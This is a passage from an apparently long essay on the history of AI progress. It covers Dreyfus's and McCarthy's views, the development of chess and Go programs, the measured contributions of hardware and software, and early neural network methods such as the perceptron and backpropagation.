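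Dreyfus called the third "ambiguity tolerance", and took his main example from Bar-Hillel. A boy looks for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that "pen" means a playpen, because they know how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could work this out. He thought it would be useless to give the computer an encyclopaedia, because the facts people know are in some sense infinite in number. Dreyfus added that people don't need to remove all ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, but neither needs a distance in metres to understand it.

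Recognising complicated patterns takes all these abilities together, a combination Dreyfus called perspicuous grouping. A person can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical Cézanne, even if no list of features fits every Cézanne and nothing else.

The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that much of this list merely redescribes the problem. Telling the essential from the inessential is a large part of solving hard problems, not a special method for solving them, so saying that machines can't do it just means that they can't solve the problems. The rest of the list describes what thinking feels like. A machine may never experience a problem falling into place, but nobody has shown that it needs to in order to solve one.

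This is a good objection to the claim that no computer could ever do these things, but it does not refute the narrower claim that programs which check explicit items one after another will run out of time. Papert attacked that claim too. He said Dreyfus wrote as though the only way to find an item in a long list is to check every entry, and treated the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure would work. A program that keeps a million names in alphabetical order can find any name in about 20 comparisons by halving the list at each step.

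Dreyfus had a reply in principle, illustrated by a bet on a horse race. A program could weigh each horse's age, jockey and past results, but occasionally the result depends on something else, such as a quarrel between jockey and owner, or a horse's allergy to goldenrod. A program that examines everything that might matter never finishes, while one that leaves things out will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would have caught. It is true that such a program will sometimes miss things, but this is not much of an objection, because people leave things out as well. The reviewer thought it absurd to demand that machines always be at least as intelligent as people sometimes are.

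### Lead into gold

Dreyfus compared work on thinking machines to alchemy. He said the alchemists managed to distil quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, and this encouraged them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold. He pointed out that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had given up alchemy for chemistry and then for nuclear physics. The comparison implies that refining the existing methods won't produce a thinking machine, though it doesn't rule one out. Dreyfus therefore falls on the side of a conceptual breakthrough.

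Dreyfus did not think all tasks were alike in this respect. Armer had described intelligence as a continuum, but Dreyfus divided it into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Rote association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Within reach of digital computers |
| Simple formal systems | Noughts and crosses, draughts, routine logic proofs | Within reach, with more progress to come |
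| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go, harder mathematics | Possible only to a small extent |
| Non-formal behaviour | Natural language, riddles, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Out of reach |

He wrote that significant progress in chess or language would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, for which the human brain was the only existing prototype. In the meantime, he recommended that people and computers work together. A chess player who could spot the promising area of the board and leave the counting to a machine would be formidable.

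Dreyfus accepted three premises that were awkward for his position: the brain obeys the laws of physics, equations can describe physical processes, and a digital computer can solve equations. Together, these imply that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain. Dreyfus answered that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. That may well have been true in 1965, but what counts as prohibitive depends on the computer. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do better, and complained that Dreyfus's theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

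In the 1972 book, Dreyfus sorted his opponents' beliefs into four assumptions and named each one. Roughly, the biological assumption is that nerve cells work like on-off switches; the psychological, that the mind works by applying rules to pieces of information; the epistemological, that rules can capture all intelligent behaviour, even if people don't consciously follow them; and the ontological, that the world divides into separate facts. He also put more weight on the body than he had before. In a sympathetic preface, Oettinger remarked that Dreyfus now thought computers were limited more by having no body than by having no mind.

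Dreyfus still allowed that somebody might build an artificial agent with a body, from components sufficiently like those of a human being. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought this conceded more than he realised. The reviewer argued that if we could build such an agent, we would understand how its structure produces its behaviour, and that it is hard to see why we couldn't then model that structure on a digital machine. It now looks doubtful that building the agent would mean understanding it, since engineers build large neural networks without being able to explain what they do. But modelling a structure requires only a description of it and enough computing power, so the dispute again depends on quantities that neither writer knew.

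### Small steps on a hill

In a simple mathematical version of the argument behind the monkey and the alchemists, researchers have nine possible designs for a thinking machine. Each design differs from its neighbours by one small change and has a score for how well it performs.

| Design | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |

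The researchers start with design 1. They can change one thing at a time, and they keep a change only if it raises the score. They move to design 2 and then to design 3, and their score rises from 2 to 4 to 7. They stop there because designs 2 and 4 both score lower. Each step was an improvement, and a graph of their results would have looked very promising, but they can't reach the best design, which scores 15.

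Let *r* be the largest change that the researchers can make to a design at once. They stop when no design within *r* of the current one scores higher. With *r* = 1, they stop at design 3. Steps of two or three don't help, because designs 5 and 6 also score below design 3's 7. A step of four takes them to design 7, which scores 9, and from there small changes lead to the top. In this model, a conceptual breakthrough is a step long enough to cross the valley of lower-scoring designs, and most of the progress after it is incremental.

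The valley keeps researchers from human-level performance only if the peak they are on is below that level. If a score of 6 were enough, they would not need to reach design 9. Dreyfus argued that the peak was low, taking the slowdown as evidence that the boundary was near, but he was wrong at least about chess.

For the argument to hold, every change must also make things worse. With nine designs in a row there are only two directions to try, but a real program can change in a great many ways. If each direction independently had an even chance of offering no improvement, ten directions would all fail about once in 1,000 cases, and a hundred would almost never all fail. Real changes aren't independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a picture of a single tree can mislead.

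The argument also assumes that all researchers are pursuing the same approach and that none will accept worse results for a time to try another. In practice, some people persist with methods that currently do worse, out of conviction or stubbornness. Neural networks were for years what Mitchell calls a backwater, before they overtook other methods around 2010.

Finally, the argument requires the landscape to stay the same, but computing power changes it. If faster machines raised the scores of designs 4, 5 and 6 to 7.5, 8 and 8.5, the valley would vanish, and researchers could move from design 3 to design 9 in small steps without a new idea. This is Papert's question about capacity in another form. Mitchell's account of deep neural networks suggests that something similar happened. The networks had existed since the 1970s, but they became widely useful only with huge datasets, fast parallel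 chips and better training methods. Better training methods are ideas, however, so crossing the valley still required new ideas.

### McCarthy's missing ideas

John McCarthy shared none of Dreyfus's doubts about digital computers, but he also expected small gains to fall short. In a set of lecture slides, McCarthy (2004) answered "Sure" to the question of whether we will ever reach human-level AI. He then asked whether more of the same would be enough, such as the next factor of 1,000 in computer speed, more axioms in Cyc (a large hand-built collection of common-sense facts), or bigger neural nets. He answered that it would not, and that most likely "we need fundamental new ideas".

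McCarthy held this view for a long time. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (1989), he had already said that human-level AI required major conceptual advances and was probably far off. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he reported that most researchers agreed that new ideas were needed, and concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive. That is why his forecast in 2004 was still five years or 500, as it had been in 1977.

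McCarthy also gave the example of MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood. It did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It could represent bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals or death. Adding more rules about bacteria would have improved its diagnoses without bringing it closer to common sense.

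McCarthy thought that human-level AI needed more inventions like the formal systems he and others had worked out since the 1970s, which allow a new fact to cancel an earlier conclusion. Ordinary logic never allows this, but everyday reasoning does it constantly. We hear about a bird and assume that it can fly, then hear that it is a penguin and change our minds. To show how much was still missing, McCarthy used a puzzle about finding the height of a building with a barometer. The textbook answer compares the air pressure at the top and bottom. But one could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. There is no limit to the common-sense knowledge that might help. McCarthy treated this as a research problem, although Dreyfus had seen a boundary for AI in the same observation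 about horse races.

Very large neural networks now hold conversations, which makes his remark about bigger neural nets look badly wrong. But these networks are not just larger versions of those from 2004, because they use the transformer, which dates from 2017, and training methods that came later still. Whether he was wrong depends on whether the transformer and these methods count as fundamental ideas, and he gave no test for that.

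McCarthy also made the bolder claim that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, could do at most about 160 million floating-point operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-4 would have taken about four billion years. Engineers in 1977 therefore could not have used the method that produced GPT-4, however good their ideas. McCarthy could still be right, because he was talking about a better program that nobody has found, and no one can show that there isn't one.

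Despite his one-word answer, McCarthy allowed in the same slides that a learning or evolutionary system might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how.

### First steps that led somewhere

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, revived the idea of the first-step fallacy for the age of deep learning. Her examples in 2021 were the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson system and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Admirers had described each as a step towards something much more general. She objected that people see a machine do one narrow thing amazingly well and assume the whole field is that much further along. She also pointed out that deep-learning systems often learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training examples that give correct answers for the wrong reasons and fail on new cases. Researchers were still debating whether more layers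 and data would fix this or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Her examples have turned out differently. Deep Blue's way of searching through chess moves did not lead to a machine that could talk. Larger models of the same basic design as GPT-3, with further training, followed it within a few years, and these converse, translate and write programs. If the goal was fluent conversation, GPT-3 was a step towards it, and anyone who dismissed it by comparing it to the monkey would have been wrong.

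Mitchell could fairly reply that people who commit a fallacy can still be right, because a fallacy is only a fault in reasoning. GPT-3's admirers would have needed a reason to expect the method to keep working. A smooth curve of past results is not enough, since a tree climber who plotted height against effort would also get a smooth curve up to the last branch. Pessimists who took GPT-4.5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working needed similar caution, because a slowdown is as consistent with approaching the speed of light as with reaching the top of a tree. Even if one method does reach a ceiling, developers can add another, as they did with the extra training that produces reasoning models.

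### Learning systems on ordinary computers

Current language models run on digital computers and can do many of the things in the bottom row of Dreyfus's table, including translation. They handle sentences like the one about the box and the pen with little difficulty. So Dreyfus was wrong that language would require a new sort of computer, and Bar-Hillel was wrong that no imaginable program could handle such a sentence.

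In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that the only way to get a computer to understand a natural language was to program it to learn about the world, which was a remarkably good guess for the time. But he also argued that learning a language takes the same human abilities as using one, so learning couldn't get around the difficulty. This was his most consequential mistake, because a training program can adjust a network's weights until the network uses context well, even though the program itself has no grasp of context.

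He was largely right, though, about the programs he was attacking. He said people use too many cues to list, and nobody could write down strict rules for using them. Researchers kept trying for about another twenty years. The expert systems of the 1980s, which used rules dictated by specialists, proved brittle, and Mitchell blames the common-sense knowledge that the specialists used without being aware of it. The systems that could eventually handle language did not depend on anyone writing down the rules.

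Even Dreyfus's description of the machine he was waiting for fits a neural network fairly well. He borrowed it from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer that works with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components have no simple, easily described function. A defender could therefore say that Dreyfus was right about needing a different sort of machine, and that engineers now simulate one in software. Dreyfus had already supported this defence by arguing that a computer simulating another device processes information about the device rather than what the device processes.

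With this defence, his account of human thinking may still hold, but his forecast does not. He had granted that simulation was possible in principle but ruled it out as too slow. Once simulation is fast enough to be useful, the distinction doesn't affect what the machine can do. It matters only to someone who wants to reproduce human thought, where his questions about the role of the body and of human needs remain open.

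In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother wrote that AI had been split into two factions from the beginning. One used computers to manipulate symbols and took problem solving as its model of intelligence, while the other used them to model the brain and took learning as its model. Dreyfus's 1965 paper is almost entirely about symbol-manipulating programs, but the rival approach already existed. In 1958 the New York Times had reported on Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple learning network, and the US Navy's prediction that it would one day walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron could do almost nothing then, and anyone who applied the idea of the first-step fallacy to it would have concluded that it was not progress towards human-like intelligence.

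## Chess and Go programs, 1950 to the present

Researchers have compared chess programs with human players for longer than any other kind of AI. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Shannon hoped that solving chess would act as a "wedge" for similar but more significant problems. Chess is a useful case history because its rules have stayed the same while the machines and methods have changed, so we can try to work out how much each contributed.

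### How a program chooses a move

Shannon proposed an evaluation function, a formula that scores a chess position. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so no other gain can make up for losing it. The formula also makes small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own.

The program uses this function to score positions a few moves ahead. A "ply" is one move by one player. In this example, White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and the numbers are the scores of the resulting positions from White's point of view.

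| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | What White can count on |
|---|---|---|
| A | +5, −3, 0 | −3 |
| B | +1, +2, +4 | +1 |
| C | −1, not examined, not examined | −1 at best |

Move A could win a rook, but Black will choose the reply that leads to −3. The program therefore takes the lowest number in each row and plays the move whose lowest number is highest, which is B. To look further ahead, it applies the same rule at every level, starting with the last and working back.

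Row C shows how the program can save work. It has already found that B guarantees White +1. Black's first reply to C holds White to −1, so C is worse than B whatever the other two replies lead to, and the program can skip them. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the score of the best move. If every position has 30 legal moves, a full search to six plies ends in 729 million positions. With alpha-beta, a program that happens to try the best moves first needs to score only about 54,000 of them.

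Shannon distinguished a "type A" program, which examines every move to a fixed depth, from a "type B" program, which examines only plausible moves. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*, he expected type A to be slow and weak. The first programmers had little choice but to use type B because their computers were so slow. Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 ran on a computer that did about 42,000 operations a second, and *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence* explains that the program considered only the seven moves that looked best. Considering seven moves at each position leads to 2,401 final positions after four plies, while considering 30 leads to 810,000.

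Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which he described in 1959, improved its own evaluation function. The function multiplied each feature of a position by a weight and added up the results. The program compared this total with the score it got by looking several plies ahead, then adjusted the weights to bring the total closer to that score. One copy learned this way while playing against another whose weights stayed fixed. When the learner won, the other copy took over the learner's weights. Samuel supplied the list of features, so the program could learn how much each one mattered but could not invent new ones. Chess programmers mostly continued to set their weights by hand for decades.

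### From Mac Hack to Deep Blue

Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players' ratings determines the expected score. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 200 points 76 per cent and 400 points 91 per cent.

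In 1967, Mac Hack, written at MIT, became the first program to enter a human tournament, where it drew one game and lost four against an amateur. The following year, the Scottish master David Levy bet John McCarthy that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 by 4½ to 1½. *Chess and Informatics* records that his one loss was the first game any computer had won against a master. In 1989 he lost all four games to Deep Thought.

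By 1980 the best programs no longer limited their search to plausible moves. Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Laboratories with special chess circuits, examined every move to about eight plies. It won the world computer championship in 1980, and in 1983 it achieved a performance rating of 2,363 in the US Open and earned the title of master. Shannon's type A strategy, which searches every move, had proved stronger after all. Faster hardware and alpha-beta together let Belle search deep enough that its builders did not need a better account of how masters choose their moves.

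Deep Blue came from the same tradition. Coding Horror's *Chess* lists the speeds of the machines that led up to it, which rose from 50,000 positions a second in 1985 to 200 million in 1997, doubling every year on average. In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

Chess programs' ratings rose over decades, although newspapers treated Deep Blue's match win as a sudden event. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* puts programs within the range of human ability by 1957 and reports that the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. Deep Blue won its match before then, but one match win does not prove that it was the stronger player overall. By July 2021, Stockfish 13, a free program, was rated 3,547, while no human has been rated above 2,882. If the two scales are comparable, the highest-rated human in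 history would score about 2 per cent of the points against it.

This is good evidence that performance can rise smoothly through the human range, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from ideas or from faster machines.

### Separating hardware from software

Ken Thompson tried to isolate the effect of computing power by making Belle play itself. In his first experiment, published in 1982, each version played 20 games against one that looked one ply further, at depths from three to eight plies. Each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points. In the second experiment, every version from four to nine plies played every other, 300 games in all, and the average gain was 217 points per ply. Gains seemed to level off above a rating of about 2,000.

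*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) showed that 20 games are far too few to support such figures. Belle at five plies scored 14½ out of 20 against Belle at four, a lead of about 170 rating points. Heinz's formula for the standard error of a score *w* over *n* games, √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*), gives 10 percentage points here, so the true lead could be anywhere from about 20 to 430 rating points. Heinz had a commercial program, Fritz 6, play 17,150 games against itself and established that the returns from searching deeper diminish. When he extended the experiment, the gain from one more ply fell from 169 points at six plies to 84 at twelve.

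Self-play shows how a fixed program would improve on faster hardware. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected four decades of historical chess ratings and subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution. Programs had gained about 50 points a year, perhaps half of that from hardware, although Grace called the estimates very noisy. Progress was smooth from the 1960s until about 2008, when a single jump by the program Deep Rybka 3 accounted for nearly all the progress of several years. One rating list had introduced faster computers at the same time, which could have contributed to the jump, but Grace also found it on two lists that had not.

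Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute much more of the progress to hardware. They compared the ratings of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each used. A tenfold increase in power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. Differences in power explained 88 per cent of the variation in ratings, leaving 12 per cent for everything else, including better algorithms.

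But "explained" has a statistical meaning here. Hardware and software both improved year after year, so a graph of strength against hardware also reflects any software gains that came at a similar pace. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers' own tests prove that more computing power improves play. More computing power certainly does improve play, but the tests don't show that it produced 88 per cent of the historical gain.

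A cleaner test is to run a modern program on an old computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) simulated this with Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, by limiting how many positions it could examine. It estimated that Stockfish 8 would have matched Kasparov on an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used better speed measurements and moved the date to 1997. The programs people had on their home computers reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

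The later experiment halved the program's allowance twelve times. These are the results for every fourth halving:

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

Each row has one-sixteenth of the computing power of the row above. Multiplying the power by sixteen added nine times as many rating points at the bottom of the table as at the top, so hardware's share of the progress depends on the starting point. The table also shows how much ideas can achieve. Stockfish was nearly at Kasparov's level with 68,000 positions a move, which Deep Blue examined in about a third of a millisecond. Computer rating lists aren't calibrated exactly to human ones, but this difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

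*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good home computers became about eight times as fast between those years. The old version needed 32 times the computing power to match the new one, so the software had improved more than the hardware. Giving the old version eight times the power closed between 30 and 50 per cent of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used. The experiment covered only fast games of 30 seconds or less. A comparison with a program from the 1990s failed because Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so the difference in strength could not be measured.

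All these tests count a program's stored knowledge as software, however it was made. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which proposed the comparison, warns that developers used large computers to produce some of that knowledge. Stockfish's developers, for example, play thousands of quick games to check a small change. Brundage (2015) makes the more general point in *Modeling Progress in AI* that faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and that some algorithms are valuable mainly because they let a program use more hardware. Programmers in 1997 would have had great difficulty writing Stockfish 8, even though a computer from that year could have run it.

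The chess record supports the claim that progress came from many ideas, since no single invention accounts for the programs' improvement. It counts against the claim that progress came mainly from larger machines, because "about half" is a fairer estimate of the hardware's share than 88 per cent.

### Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points and try to surround territory. After one move each there are about 130,000 possible positions, compared with 400 in chess. The stones have no fixed values, so nobody could write a formula like Shannon's that worked well. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

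Go programs improved slowly but fairly steadily over the long run. Go players measure strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game, and Grace found that programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was less even from year to year. In an annual challenge against strong teenagers, the handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but it also went three years without falling.

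In 2006 Go programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which doesn't need a formula for judging positions. The program plays many games from the current position to the end, choosing moves largely at random, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. It then plays more of these trial games from the moves that are doing well, and builds a tree of replies beneath them. Programs soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine board.

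Monte Carlo tree search is a reasonable candidate for a conceptual breakthrough because it replaced an accurate evaluator of Go positions, which nobody could build. But it had clear precedents. Bernd Brügmann had tried random trial games in Go in 1993, and tree search was as old as computer chess. Progress on the full 19×19 board was also gradual. Zen, a leading program, improved by close to one rank a year from 2009 to 2013.

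AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, then beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It used neural networks to guide a Monte Carlo search. One network learned which moves a strong player would consider from millions of positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. Another estimated who was winning. These networks did the same jobs as the selection of plausible moves and the evaluation function in Shannon's type B program, but no programmer had to write the rules for either.

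The size of AlphaGo's jump over earlier programs depends on the measure. DeepMind's paper reported an Elo rating of 2,890 for AlphaGo on a single machine and 1,929 for the best earlier program. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year, so the 961-point gap equals more than 11 years of progress. Measuring by handicap stones suggests a smaller jump. In 2014 a leading program could beat a professional with a four-stone start. At a gain of one stone a year, programs would have matched professionals in about 2018, so AlphaGo was only two or three years early. Neither estimate is exact, because the Elo figures come from different scales and the handicap figure is based on very few games.

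Money clearly helped AlphaGo. Most Go programs had come from individuals, pairs or small university groups, while DeepMind put about twenty people on AlphaGo and trained its networks for about four weeks on 50 graphics processors. But extra hardware during play explains only a small part of the 961-point gap between AlphaGo on a single machine and its rivals. When DeepMind spread AlphaGo over about 25 times as many processors, its rating rose by 250 points. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points in Go. At that rate, gaining 961 points from hardware alone would take about 8,000 times as much computing power, and AlphaGo's single machine had far less of an advantage than that. Computing power also explained only 49 per cent of the variation in strength among Go programs, against 88 per cent in chess.

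Most of the jump therefore came from combining neural networks with search, and from the computing power DeepMind used to train them. Researchers had trained networks to predict Go moves before AlphaGo, and learning an evaluation through self-play goes back to Samuel. AlphaGo fits quite well with the claim that progress comes from many ideas, but contradicts the claim that performance rises smoothly.

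DeepMind simplified the method in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same procedure, starting from the rules. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It needed 5,000 specialised processors to generate its training games. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, so the best conventional program now uses a learned evaluation too.

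### The Bitter Lesson

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually stalls, and a more general method that can use much more computing power overtakes theirs. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computers get faster. Chess researchers who had worked on human-like strategy were dismayed when deep search won, and Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later. Sutton found further cases in speech recognition and computer vision.

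Sutton's essay argues that the ideas that last are those that rely little on human knowledge of a particular problem, and the history of games mostly supports this. Alpha-beta, Monte Carlo search and self-play all contain very little knowledge of any particular game, and AlphaZero got stronger after DeepMind removed the human examples. The essay is often read as saying that ideas hardly matter, which would make it a version of the larger-machines claim. The Stockfish experiments are strong evidence against that reading, since better software improved play as much as many times more hardware would have.

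The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same year, in *A Better Lesson*, that people had only shifted their ingenuity to other parts of the work. Human designers gave the successful computer vision networks, for instance, a structure that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. AlphaGo's networks shared that structure, which suits Go because the same pattern of stones can occur anywhere on the board. Sutton could accept this and reply that such assumptions are more general than a list of Go proverbs. But then his lesson still gives human insight a large role, because somebody has to find the general method, and Sutton doesn't estimate in the essay how long that will take.

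Brooks also objected that computing power may not keep getting cheaper at the old rate. If, as Thompson and colleagues estimate, each gain of about 240 rating points in chess takes ten times the computing power, steady progress requires exponential growth in hardware, and its cost will also grow exponentially once hardware stops getting cheaper. Better ideas would then matter more, though this bears more on whether Sutton's rule will keep holding than on his account of the past.

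### What board games can show

Board games are unusually well suited to programs. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear result, so a program can play and score millions of practice games without human help. Nobody can score a million conversations with the same certainty. Grace also warned that things people can easily measure may improve faster than things they can't, partly because developers aim to improve what they measure. The chess record shows that a long series of modest improvements can take a machine past human ability in one task, but it is much weaker evidence that the same will happen in tasks with no agreed score.

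Games also show, more clearly than almost any other task, that a machine can match human performance without reproducing human thought. Newell and Simon's human player considered fewer than 100 positions before moving, while Deep Blue could examine 36 billion in three minutes. McCarthy had hoped that chess would do for AI what the fruit fly did for genetics, but in 1997 he complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who spent their time breeding fruit flies to race. His complaint is fair if the purpose was to understand people, but Deep Blue still showed that machines can match human results by small steps.

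AlphaGo resembles a human player in using learned judgement to decide which moves deserve attention, but it acquired that judgement very differently. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, whereas a professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

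## The ideas behind learning systems, from the perceptron to reasoning models

AlphaGo's networks learned to judge Go positions using methods that researchers had developed decades earlier, mostly for other tasks. If a single conceptual breakthrough separates today's systems from the programs Wilkes could write, it is probably somewhere in the history of those methods. That history includes at least seven candidates, from the perceptron of the late 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. To qualify, an idea should have made possible a task that no refinement of earlier methods could do. Many very good ideas don't qualify because they only improved poor results.

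### The perceptron and the missing layer

The historian Thomas Haigh describes the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM). A 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. In a simple perceptron, an output is "yes" if the weighted total of its inputs is above zero and "no" otherwise. The weights change only when the answer is wrong. After a wrong "no", the machine raises the weight of every input that was on, and after a wrong "yes", it lowers the weights of those inputs.

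Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described networks of such units in 1943, though theirs did not learn. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, Schmidhuber (2014) calls the early learning networks variants of linear regression, a method that Gauss and Legendre published in the early 1800s.

In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a proof that a perceptron with one layer of weights cannot learn some very simple rules. The usual example, which *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) also uses, is "exclusive or", where the answer should be "yes" only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let *b* be a constant that the unit always adds. With both inputs off, the total is *b*, which must be zero or less for the unit to answer "no". With one input on, *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* must each be above zero, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, is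 too. Removing one *b* can't lower that sum, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* is also above zero, and the unit wrongly answers "yes" when both inputs are on.

A middle layer solves the problem. One middle unit comes on if at least one input is on, another comes on only if both are, and the output is "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Adjusting the single-layer machine could never have achieved this, so the extra layer is the clearest example of a conceptual breakthrough in this history.

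It is also very small, and it was not new in 1969. Schmidhuber lists a 1961 network with a middle layer. From 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained deeper networks one layer at a time, and by 1971 Ivakhnenko had described one with eight layers. So some people at the time did know how to train such networks, contrary to what is often said, but hardly any of those who gave up on them after reading Minsky and Papert did.

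### Backpropagation

Once a network has a middle layer, any of its weights could have contributed to a wrong answer. Backpropagation calculates how much each one did. The smallest such network has one input, one middle unit and one output. In this example, the input is 2, the first weight is 0.5, the second weight is 3, and the output should be 5.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network forwards | 2 × 0.5 = 1, then 1 × 3 | Output 3 |
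| Find the error | 3 − 5 | −2 |
| Second weight's share | Error × the number that entered this weight: −2 × 1 | −2 |
| Pass the error back to the middle unit | Error × second weight: −2 × 3 | −6 |
| First weight's share | Middle unit's error × the number that entered this weight: −6 × 2 | −12 |
| Move each weight against its share, by 0.02 times as much | 3 + 0.04 and 0.5 + 0.24 | 3.04 and 0.74 |

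With the new weights the output is 2 × 0.74 × 3.04, or about 4.5, which is much closer to 5. Each weight's share is the rate at which half the squared error changes as that weight changes, and the multiplications follow from the chain rule of calculus. A real middle unit has many incoming weights. The program works out the unit's −6 once, uses it for all of them, and then passes the error back another layer.

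Without backpropagation, a researcher could still find each weight's share of the error by nudging that weight, running the network again and seeing how the error changed. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had 60 million weights, so each correction would have taken 60 million runs. Backpropagation needs only about two runs' worth of work because, as Schmidhuber notes, the backward pass takes essentially as much computation as the forward one. AlexNet took five to six days to train. Nudging the weights one at a time would have taken more than 400,000 years on the same hardware. Backpropagation therefore made it practical to train large deep networks, which was already possible in principle.

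Backpropagation also overcame a limit of Samuel's draughts program, which could not create new features. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in experiments that the middle layers of a network trained by backpropagation learn useful features that nobody has specified.

They were far from the first to think of backpropagation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces it to control theory, where engineers around 1960 used the same mathematics to find the best way to steer a system over time. One of them, Hubert Dreyfus's brother Stuart, published a derivation in 1962 that uses only the chain rule. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general procedure in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, without mentioning neural networks. Paul Werbos said he worked it out in 1971, but according to *The Backstory of Backpropagation* he could not get it published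 until about 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it by 1985. Synced (2020) reported that when Schmidhuber complained publicly about who was getting the credit, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation.

So many people discovered the idea that it can't have been far beyond the mathematics of the 1960s. It disappointed people at first, and by the late 1980s it seemed to work only for networks with few layers. Each layer multiplies the error signal by the slope of its units' response, and for one common type of unit that slope is never more than 0.25. After ten such layers, the slopes alone can shrink the signal to a millionth, so the weights in the early layers barely change. Researchers did not fully understand this problem until 1991. Meanwhile, a rival statistical method, the support vector machine, did better at reading handwritten digits.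 *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton said this was why machine-learning researchers lost interest.

### The convolutional network of 2012

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. AlexNet's first layer had 96 filters, each with an 11-by-11 grid of weights for each of three colours. The program slides each filter across the picture and records how well it matches at every position. Further layers look for patterns in those records. The first layer needs about 35,000 weights. If each of its 290,400 units had a separate weight for every colour value in the picture, it would need about 44 billion.

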